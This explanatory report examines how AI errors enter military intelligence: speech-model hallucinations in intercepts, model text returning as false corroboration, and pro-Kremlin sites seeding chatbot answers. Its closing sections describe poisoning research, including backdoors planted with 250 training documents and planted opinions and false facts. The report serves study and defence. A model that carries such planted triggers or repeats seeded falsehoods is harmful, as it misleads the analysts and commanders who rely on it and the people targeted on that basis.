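A speech-recognition model converts a recording into numbers that describe the sound. It then writes the transcript one token at a time, as a chatbot does, but each token's probability depends on the sound as well as the words already written. The earlier words help when a passing truck drowns out half a word, because they usually show what the word was. But when the recording contains little or no speech, the model can still produce text, guided almost entirely by the earlier words and the patterns of its training text.

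In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) studied invented transcripts in two open speech models by tracking attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input counts towards the next token. In correct transcripts, the weight moved along the recording in step with the words, but in invented ones it fell back to the opening moments, so the text no longer followed what the speaker was saying.

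Several features of intercepted speech make this kind of failure, or a related one, more likely (the examples are invented):

- Noise and silence. There are no words to transcribe, so the model writes phrases that were common in its training data.
- Dialect. A model trained mostly on formal speech gives a dialect word a low probability and may write a formal word that sounds similar.
- Rare names. A village that never appeared in the training text comes out as a better-known town with a similar name, and the reader finds it on the map.
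- Code words. A smuggler says "the furniture arrives on Thursday". A model that turns an odd sentence into a more usual one destroys the clue.

Invented text differs from a misheard or mistranslated word because it corresponds to nothing in the recording. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives "orchestra violence" as an example of a misheard "orchestra violins". A reader can often work out the right word from a mistake like that, but invented text has no original wording to recover.

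### The Whisper study

Whisper is a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe 13,140 segments, averaging 10 seconds each, from recorded English interviews. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and leaves long pauses in speech.

The researchers ran every segment twice, looked for extra words that differed between the runs, and checked the candidates by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a mixing bowl and softened butter, and the second added an egg wash. These additions are confabulations in the strict sense. The method misses any invention that is identical in both runs, so the count is probably too low.

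Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in 187 segments (1.4%) and in 312 of 26,280 transcripts (1.2%). They judged 38% of the 312 harmful. Violent content appeared in 19%, false names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false authority, such as thanks to viewers or made-up web addresses, in 8%, with some overlap. The transcript of one speaker's story about a boy and an umbrella added a "terror knife" and several killings. Another speaker's transcript added an uncle who led "related units". Either addition could draw the attention of an analyst looking for militants.

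The transcripts contained invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Non-speech made up 41% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the other recordings, so pauses seem to raise the risk, though not by much in this sample.

When the researchers retested the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12. OpenAI had updated Whisper shortly before, which probably explains most of the improvement, but some segments would have had no inventions on any new run because the inventions vary between runs. Speech systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same segments. Because Whisper had failed on all of these segments, the comparison could not reveal segments on which only another system would fail, and it was too limited to support Koenecke and colleagues'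 conclusion that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

### What later models have achieved

Later tests did find inventions in other developers' models. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran seven leading speech models on companies' earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. People then listened to the segments on which the models disagreed most and marked every invention. Waldendorf and colleagues used European Parliament speeches and ordinary telephone calls, and had software label the inventions. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) describes a test on noise alone, where the correct transcript is empty.

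| Recordings | Models | Outputs with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| English parliamentary speech (Waldendorf and colleagues) | Qwen-2-Audio, Voxtral-3B | 1.1% for both |
| German parliamentary speech (same) | same | 5.7%, 6.3% |
| English telephone calls (same) | same | 20.6%, 15.8% |
| Hardest segments of earnings calls (Barański and colleagues) | seven models | 21–44% |
| Noise without speech (*Whisper-Aware LLM*) | Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR, Funasr-ASR | 25–29% |

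The telephone calls are the closest match to intercepts, but their invention rates of 16–21% probably include some mishearings. The software labeled an output as invented when its word errors and its drift in meaning together passed a threshold, which the researchers had set using parliamentary speech. On that speech, the label was right 98% of the time but missed more than half of the inventions. Telephone utterances can be two words long, so a single misheard word can produce an error rate of 50%.

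Barański and colleagues warn that their rates don't describe normal use, because they chose difficult audio, but the rates are still useful for comparing models. Whisper's second large version invented text in 44% of the segments and its third in 24%. For at least six of the seven models, GPT-4o mini, the language model they used as a judge, rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severe, meaning that they contradicted or altered what the speaker had said.

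Word error rate, the usual accuracy measure, hides much of this invention because it counts wrong, missing and added words alike. A transcript with a few harmless slips can score the same as one with an invented clause. Barański and colleagues found inventions in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%.

Developers have made the clearest progress on noise. The *Whisper-Aware LLM* system wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise files in a test set its developers assembled, against 25% or more for the models it was compared with. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, changed Whisper's internal signals as it ran and cut its rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 87% to 27%. An earlier test of the same Whisper version had found a rate of 40%, according to *Reducing Hallucinated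 Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rate evidently depends on which sounds the testers choose, so a seller's figure for noise means little without the test recordings.

General-purpose models can fail in the same way. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), the recording contained no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview invented a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash invented "She asked if I had seen the movie." Another model correctly identified white noise. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

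The two models that Waldendorf and colleagues tested invented text five to six times as often in German as in English, although German has plenty of training material. The test covered four European languages, so its rates can't be applied to a Gazan or Lebanese dialect. An agency would need to test models on its own recordings from the region.

For translation, the same researchers had a scoring model rate each output and labeled the worst 5% as hallucinations. They chose that cutoff, so the 5% doesn't measure how often hallucinations occur. The labeled outputs also mix inventions with bad mistranslations, since either can score low.

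### What reporters learned about Israeli intercepts

An Associated Press investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), reported that the Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. The military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The reporters noted that Whisper can make up text, but they could not tell from the company data they reviewed which OpenAI models the military used, and nothing public establishes that Whisper transcribed intercepts.

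The longer Associated Press version describes a mistranslation of an Arabic word that means both "payment" and the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. An unnamed intelligence officer said the machine translation used the wrong meaning and the person verifying it did not notice at first. The error could have put people who talked about payments on target lists. The officer caught it, and said he was there by chance. He also said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

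The "payment" error was a mistranslation, since the speaker did use the word. It is worrying because the safeguard was in place. The Israeli military said an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, and somebody did check this translation.

The same officer described a different error. Several people's files contained a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, an exam list with at least 1,000 students' names. The system had flagged the students as potential militants. The title was apparently legible and correct, so a perfect translation would not have prevented the mistake.

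Fortune reports that Microsoft has since said it supplied the Israeli military with AI services, including language translation. Microsoft later cut off Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, from some cloud storage and AI services, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It did so because of reporting on the storage of intercepted calls, not because of the quality of the translations.

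Unit 8200 has also built its own model. Three security sources confirmed the project in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. One source put the training text at 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepts. The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation adds that the training covered Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether anyone had used it.

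The officer who said he led the project said existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of news and official writing. Training on real calls should help with dialect, but +972 Magazine gives no error rates for the model. An army spokesperson said a rigorous process ensures the greatest possible accuracy.

Smaller models already transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. Commanders who don't know Arabic can read the results without going through the unit's language centers, so the people most likely to notice a wrong word may never see it. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that accuracy was not the most pressing problem in the West Bank, where a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone. But that low threshold makes invented text matter more, because one alarming phrase may be enough to get someone detained.

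### One invented word, from recording to report

Suppose an intercepted call contains the sentence "Send the boys to the garage tomorrow", followed by four seconds of engine noise. The caller owns a repair shop and the boys are his apprentices. The speech model transcribes the sentence correctly but adds one word where there was only noise. Many of the inventions Koenecke and colleagues found were also additions to otherwise accurate transcripts.

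| Stage | Text | Does it match the previous stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Send the boys to the garage tomorrow. (engine noise) | – |
| Arabic transcript | Send the boys to the garage tomorrow, armed. | no |
| English translation | Send the boys to the garage tomorrow, armed. | yes |
| Summary | Caller ordered armed men to a garage on 14 May. | broadly |
| Report | An intercepted call indicates that an armed group will gather at a garage on 14 May. | yes |

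The summary changed "boys" to "men", a reasonable reading once the boys are described as armed, so the invented word also changed the meaning of a correct one.

A careful reader who asked for the report's source would receive a real call, with the right phone number, date and location, and a translation containing the word "armed". A linguist who compared the translation with the Arabic transcript would also find nothing wrong, because the error is in the transcript, which doesn't match the recording. Even if the speech model had marked the word as unclear, the mark could have been lost in any of the three rewrites, since summaries often drop such doubts. Some models translate speech straight into English, leaving no Arabic text to check.

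The Associated Press reports that intercepted calls also feed Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. If an invented word reached such a system, it would become part of a person's score, and someone reading the score would have no sentence to check. The Associated Press describes no case in which this happened.

### Checks that reach back to the sound

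The most direct safeguard is to keep each phrase of the text linked to the matching few seconds of audio in every later document. In the Israeli system, listening to the original takes an extra step. With a link in the report, a commander who knows no Arabic could play the end of the call and notice that nobody is speaking when the word "armed" appears. Catching a mistranslation would still require someone who knows the language.

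Researchers also listen to the recordings to establish what was said in these tests. In the *HALAS* study, pairs of trained listeners agreed closely on which words were invented, and they often found errors in the reference transcripts. They marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. Intelligence transcripts should also allow speech to be marked "inaudible", because a marked gap is far safer than a guess.

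A second model offers an easier check, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the Whisper study, any of the five rival systems would have exposed all 187 faulty segments. But Barański and colleagues found 13 phrases, including "okay", "thank you" and "yeah", that all seven of their models had invented at some point. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that some models also inherit Whisper's defects because their developers trained them on Whisper's transcripts. The second model should therefore come from a different developer and be trained on different data. Running the same model twice is a weaker check because it reveals only the inventions that change between runs.

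Software can also delete phrases that a model is known to invent. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the phrases Whisper invents most often so that they could be removed. In the *HALAS* test, each model's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions on average. But these phrases include words such as "yes" and "okay". If a man on an intercepted call answers an order with "yes", a filter that removes the word deletes evidence of his answer. Filtering also leaves the unusual inventions, which are more likely to mislead an analyst.

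Word-level confidence would let the software highlight doubtful words, but the available evidence is for whole utterances. On telephone calls, Waldendorf and colleagues found that Qwen-2-Audio's average uncertainty identified 83% of the inventions while flagging 38% of all utterances. In 1,000 utterances with 206 inventions, that means about 380 flags, of which about 170 are correct, and about 35 missed inventions. With Voxtral-3B, the same measure identified 55%. Highlighting each word might work better, because an average can hide one doubtful word in a long, clear sentence, but these results don't establish that.

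The remaining check is the linguist who reviews the output. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which describes a way of retraining Whisper that cut its inventions on non-speech audio by more than 80%, says reviewers can recognize and remove most inventions in recorded speech. That is believable for "thank you for watching" in the middle of a phone call, but much less so for "armed". The "payment" case shows that a reviewer can miss a wrong word that fits what the unit expects to find.

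There are too few linguists to review everything, so they should spend their time on passages that would change a decision, such as one where a single word makes apprentices look like a target. It probably also helps to listen to the recording before reading the machine's transcript, because a linguist who reads the transcript first will expect to hear its words in the engine noise. The *HALAS* listeners played the recording before reading any transcript, then played it again.

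## How can a model's own text return as apparent confirmation?

An analyst who doubts a chatbot's claim will normally look for a second source. That check fails if the second source's claim also originally came from the chatbot. This is circular reporting, the mistake of counting one source as several.

Intelligence services made this mistake before they had language models. In 2002 the CIA had reports from a foreign service that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger. That November a French official told the State Department that France also had information about such an attempt and believed it. This seemed to confirm the reports, but according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the US government learned in March 2003 that the French had based their assessment on the same documents that the United States had given to UN nuclear inspectors. Days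 later the inspectors announced that the documents were not authentic.

A language model can word the same claim differently every time, so two paraphrases of one guess look like the work of two authors. Exact copies, such as those of a forged contract, are easier to catch because anyone who compares them can see that they are one document.

### What a copied report is worth

Suppose that one bridge in ten in a region can carry 60 tonnes. Reports say "60 tonnes" about 80% of these strong bridges and, wrongly, about 20% of the weak ones. Such a report is therefore four times as likely for a strong bridge as for a weak one. For 1,000 bridges, the numbers work out as follows:

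| Evidence that a bridge carries 60 tonnes | Strong bridges | Weak bridges | Chance that the bridge is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One report | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| One report and a copy of it | 80 | 180 | 31% |

Working in odds gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 9, and one report multiplies them by four, to 4 to 9. A second independent report multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 9, which is a probability of 64%. A copy of the first report leaves the odds at 4 to 9, because it would read the same whether the bridge was strong or weak.

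Often the reader can't tell whether the second report is a copy. If the chance is even, the right probability is 40%, which is closer to the 31% for one report than to the 64% for two independent reports. A copy always agrees with the original, while an independent report sometimes disagrees, so agreement makes copying more likely.

These figures assume that the first report was informative. If a model outputs "60 tonnes" equally often for strong and weak bridges, its answer carries no information, and the chance stays at 10% however many documents repeat it.

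### One guess in four documents

In this invented example, a planner asks an AI assistant for a bridge's load limit. None of the assistant's documents gives one, but it answers "60 tonnes", and the planner puts that in a staff estimate. Weeks later, a planner in another brigade wants to confirm the number.

The second planner's assistant searches the shared document collection, finds the estimate and answers "60 tonnes", with a valid citation to an official document. The retrieval system has worked as designed. The answer matches its source, so software that compares the two will find no error.

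The planner then phones a neighboring unit, whose staff have asked the same model and also got 60 tonnes. This is likely on a platform such as GenAI.mil, where many units share a small number of models. The two units would notice an error only if their answers differed. A low temperature helps to protect caveats in summaries, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat a wrong answer. Even another company's model may give the same wrong number, because developers train on much of the same public text.

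A web search turns up a local history site that gives the same limit. Its owner had a chatbot fill in the details of the area's bridges.

Finally, the planner finds a daily summary that mentions the 60-tonne bridge. Another model condensed it from the original staff estimate, but the summary does not name the estimate, so the two look like separate sources. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes this weakness in generated assessments, which can include phrases such as "we assess with moderate confidence" without recording which source supports each sentence.

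The planner now has four documents or answers, but all of them go back to models' guesses, and nobody has measured the bridge. If they were independent reports, they would raise the chance from 10% to 97%, enough to persuade many people to send a heavy vehicle across.

### Reports to Congress

The Pentagon may already be adding AI-written text to its files that could later return as apparent confirmation. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described loading "all the papers" for an annual report to Congress into an AI tool, which drafted the report in five hours instead of 200. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000.

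If next year's papers include this year's AI-drafted report, any error nobody caught will become source material, and a false figure that appears two years running will look consistent. The five hours would have to include time for checking, and *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* notes that it is unclear how the Pentagon reviews these reports for accuracy. The Pentagon did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

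Both articles repeat a remark by Pentagon official Jacob Glassman that a short-staffed team had called its AI-generated report the best it had written in five years. Both took the remark from DefenseScoop, so all three accounts rest on one official repeating what the team said about its own work. Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot check it.

### An encyclopedia written by models

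For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory alone. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and two open models wrote 120,000 each. The articles are meant for studying what models know and are not presented as a reference work. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the project, warns that nobody has audited most of the roughly 1.3 million pages. Even a perfect factuality score is based on only about ten claims sampled from an article.

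LLMpedia's *U.S. Army TRADOC*, an entry on the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, dates the command to 1973 but states that its formation drew on doctrine from Operation Desert Storm, which took place in 1991, and Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003. It also lists the Yom Kippur War among the influences on the studies that led to the command, although the Army set up the command in July 1973 and the war began that October.

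A reader can catch these errors from the dates alone. The entry also gives a garrison, Fort Eustis, and a motto, "Trust and Lead", which don't look odd and which a reader would have to check against the Army's own pages. An analyst is more likely to copy a detail like the motto than the muddled history.

The page carries a clear notice that a language model wrote it and that it may contain hallucinations, but software that collects web pages may keep the article without the notice. Other machine-written text has no notice, or appears under a name that readers trust. KPMG, the consulting firm, withdrew a report on AI in business after the research group GPTZero found AI-generated errors and false claims in its case studies.

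Agreement between encyclopedias is weak evidence too. Language models are trained on Wikipedia, so an LLMpedia article that matches it may be repeating it. Saeed and Razniewski found that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, resembles Wikipedia about twice as closely as LLMpedia does, and suggest that such similarity may come from rewriting. An analyst who cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may therefore have only one source.

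The errors on all of these pages were accidental, but an adversary could also publish false pages in the hope that models will repeat them.

### Whether it has happened in a military case

None of the best-known military errors is a confirmed case of a model's text coming back as apparent evidence for itself. In the Chinese ship episode, a chatbot's answer became an intelligence report, but no public evidence indicates that anyone later mistook a copy of it for an independent source. The Army's outdated test question came from an old manual. British police used a football match that Copilot had invented, but they believed it without a second source.

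Less prominent cases may exist, but an armed force would have trouble recognizing one without a record of which sentences a model wrote.

### What the sourcing rules require

US intelligence agencies have had rules against circular reporting since before chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The note should cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. The directive also strongly encourages analysts to state which sources are "meaningfully corroborative". Analysts must keep records of sources that may disappear, such as chat session transcripts, for at least a year. ODNI issued the directive in 2015, when "chat session" presumably meant a chat between people, but the wording also fits a session with a chatbot.

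An analyst who looked for the original source of the bridge's limit would find none. But the directive probably would not apply, because it covers only listed products from the analytic branches of intelligence agencies, and a brigade's staff estimate is not one of them. It also makes an exception for urgent work, including unit-level military operations. Analysts can send out such a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days, but other reports may have repeated the claim by then.

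Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, signed in December 2024, applies the directive to public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and it urges agencies to share less "unevaluated" open-source data. It was the first version to cover AI, according to Pangea Research. Analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for the reader to judge what it contributed, since a different version of the tool or a different prompt can produce a different answer. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data and what the provider changed.

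That last rule fits language models well, because a model is more like a data reseller than a witness. But unlike a reseller, which can usually name its suppliers, a model answering from memory cannot reliably name its sources. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by the software company Babel Street, gives a sample citation for generated text. The citation consists of the platform's name and the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. This shows a reader how the text was made, but not whether the articles cited in it exist.

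A third directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires an agency to tell recipients when the agency's AI has produced or substantially influenced the data, for example through a watermark, unless operations or security prevent it. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as the public. The public copy is on ODNI's archive site, so the policy may have changed.

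The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, already labels every AI-generated product with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth of the agency said, according to Breaking Defense. For ordinary Air Force documents, a proposal published by Air University would have authors disclose their use of AI, certify that the generated information is accurate and cite each generated passage.

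### Which safeguards stop which route

A label marks a text as machine-written. A provenance record lists, for each claim, its source document or the model, version and prompt that produced it. Separate storage keeps machine-drafted text out of the collection that assistants search. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these measures against circular reporting, so the ratings below come from reasoning about how each one works.

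| Route | Label | Provenance record | Separate storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored report comes back in a search | helps if every passage carries it | helps | helps |
| Two units ask the same model | little help | helps if it names the model | no help |
| Web page written by a model | helps only if the site adds one and the collector keeps it | rarely available | keeps it apart from official reports |
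| Summary cited as a source | little help | helps | helps if staff cannot cite the summaries |

Labels are the easiest to add but also the easiest to lose. When search software splits the bridge estimate into passages, a notice on the cover page is separated from the sentence about 60 tonnes. Labels also become less informative as more staff use AI, because a label that appears on most reports can't help a reader tell a checked figure from a guess. The Air University proposal partly addresses this by having a person certify the text, but a hurried author can sign without checking.

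Storing documents that contain machine-written text separately has a similar problem, because GenAI.mil already has so many users that this could eventually include most new documents. It would be more practical to keep a claim out of the search collection until someone has traced it to a source other than a model.

Provenance records cover the most routes, though they take the most work. Software should log the documents it retrieves, because a model asked for its sources may invent one. In the bridge example, the log would be empty, so the second planner could see that the number did not come from a retrieved document. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* describes a software vendor's proposal that each intelligence product also carry a record of what the AI suggested and what the analyst accepted or rejected. That would help a reviewer, as long as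 the record stays with the text when someone pastes it into another document.

These measures do little about web pages that other people publish. For something that rarely changes, such as a bridge, an analyst can look for a page archived before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, since a chatbot is unlikely to have written it. For recent events, the analyst has to find out who first published the claim and how they knew.

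## Can an adversary plant falsehoods that models will repeat?

An adversary can plant falsehoods that models will repeat, at least on subjects about which little else has been written. In March 2025, auditors asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites, and a third of the answers repeated the claims. A month later, other researchers put different questions to four chatbots, and the figure was 5%. Both tests used civilian chatbots that search the web. Nobody appears to have published such a rate for an assistant that an armed force uses.

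An outsider invents a planted falsehood on purpose, unlike an ordinary hallucination or a model's own guess that returns to it by accident. If an enemy publishes a page falsely claiming that a flood has closed a mountain pass, an assistant may repeat the claim and link to the page. Checking the answer against the page will not expose the lie because the two match, and if an officer asks again, the assistant will probably find the same page.

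False text can reach an answer by three routes, which differ in what the officer sees and in how anyone can remove the claim.

| Where the false text is | What the reader sees | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's training text | an answer with no source | further training, or a new model |
| On a web page that the assistant finds | a link, if the assistant gives one | block the page |
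| In the collection that the assistant searches | a citation that looks official | delete the document |

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network ("pravda" is Russian for "truth") is a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes the network as 182 domains and subdomains that are awkward to use and draw little human engagement.

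In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, warned in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* that the network "appears to be set up to flood" language models with pro-Kremlin content. This judgment about the network's purpose doesn't establish that any model absorbed the content.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test covered 15 claims, according to *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025). The chatbots correctly identified the claim as disinformation in 48% of answers, and 18% of answers were inconclusive, according to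 The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard's Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues doubted that the network had done so. They gave the same 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each in Britain and in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the false claim.

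All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions. Prompts borrowed from NewsGuard produced 14, and prompts written to match obscure Pravda stories produced 20. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever is available.

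| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Questions | on 15 Pravda claims | 13 prompts: 5 from NewsGuard, 5 obscure, 3 widely debunked |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | probably about 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |

The figure of 450 assumes that each chatbot received 45 prompts, as Claude did in a NewsGuard audit two months later.

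### Why the two rates differ

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules. They also accuse it of grouping answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. The breakdown in The Decoder lists debunked claims separately, which is hard to reconcile with that last criticism, but outsiders would need to see the answers to settle the matter.

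The choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160 of the 416 answers in the Harvard study. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those prompts, their false-answer rate would have been 13%, well below 33%.

The choice of chatbots probably explains a good deal more, since an average over ten chatbots depends heavily on which ten are tested. In the Harvard study, Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit of Pravda claims, Claude gave false information in response to only 3 of 45 prompts (7%), so NewsGuard's method could produce a figure close to Harvard's.

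Both rates also rest on very few questions. Repeating 13 prompts 32 times measures how consistent the answers are, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. A different set of 13 could easily have moved the result by several points.

The Harvard study describes the danger as small for ordinary users, who would have to ask a very specific question on a poorly covered subject to encounter it. Intelligence analysts ask such questions as part of their job, for example about a minor commander or a village road. Nearly all of the Pravda citations came from Copilot. If all of them did, Copilot cited a Pravda site in 34 of its 80 answers to narrow questions, or 43%.

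For such an analyst, it matters little whether the network targets data voids, because it publishes millions of articles and will fill some voids by accident. Alyukov and colleagues argue that it doesn't target them, because it translates pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not the Western press has covered them.

### Audits since the dispute

NewsGuard has continued to test chatbots on false claims in the news, from Russia and elsewhere. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated a false claim in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of remaining answers, which presumably corrected the claim, rose from 51% to 65%. Chatbots now searched the web instead of declining to answer, which made them both more useful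 and more dangerous.

In January 2026 the rate was still above 28% across 11 chatbots and ten claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The claims change between audits, so the small drop from 35% may not reflect any improvement.

Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, audited chatbots in seven languages and found that they failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, counting both false answers and refusals as failures. An analyst who searches in an adversary's language may therefore get worse answers than one who searches in English. During the 2026 war with Iran, NewsGuard also tested Claude on ten false claims from Iranian state-affiliated or pro-Iran sources. Claude gave false information in four answers, and NewsGuard found that its performance had worsened since earlier audits.

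### Text that enters training data

The Pravda audits reveal little about training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page its model never saw in training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny fraction of the archive, since each monthly release contains about two billion items.

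DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cut-off of December 2023, before most of them existed. So the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an older article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it continued the article almost word for word. But they could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. The RT result shows that the model had memorized the text, but not that a chatbot would offer the story as fact to someone asking about Ukraine.

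### What 250 documents can do

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much planted text it takes to change a model. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

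The attack worked with 250 documents on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Attacks of this kind do not appear to require control of a fixed share of the text, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed. Such a requirement would have made larger models harder to attack.

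The experiment tested whether models would produce gibberish after an unusual phrase, not whether they would repeat false facts. Nothing else in the training text contradicts the link between the phrase and the gibberish, whereas every accurate page about a well-known port contradicts a false claim about it. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not check whether the behavior survives realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior.

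DFRLab overstated the threat when it wrote that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models and that only a full retrain can repair the damage. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a different behavior and then continued training on clean text, and the behavior slowly weakened.

### Planted opinions and false stories

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) came closer to real propaganda by planting opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. In a simulation that did not touch live websites, they first estimated the chance that text an outsider adds to a web page would survive developers' filters. It was low, about 0.13% per page, but the web has billions of pages.

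The researchers then trained models on text of which up to 0.1% was planted. Before post-training, the planted text raised the preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Post-training on clean text cut that increase to less than 3 points. In the smallest model, the increase fell from 19 points to 7. This is mildly reassuring for the much larger models that armed forces use, though nobody has repeated the experiment at that size.

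Larger amounts of false text do change factual answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models on text in which at least half of the statements about a given fact were false. More than 55% of the answers changed from right to wrong, while general performance held up. A military that regularly updates a model on new text could therefore miss the damage if it ran only general benchmarks.

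Direct questions can also fail to reveal a planted falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings, mostly without mentioning arson.

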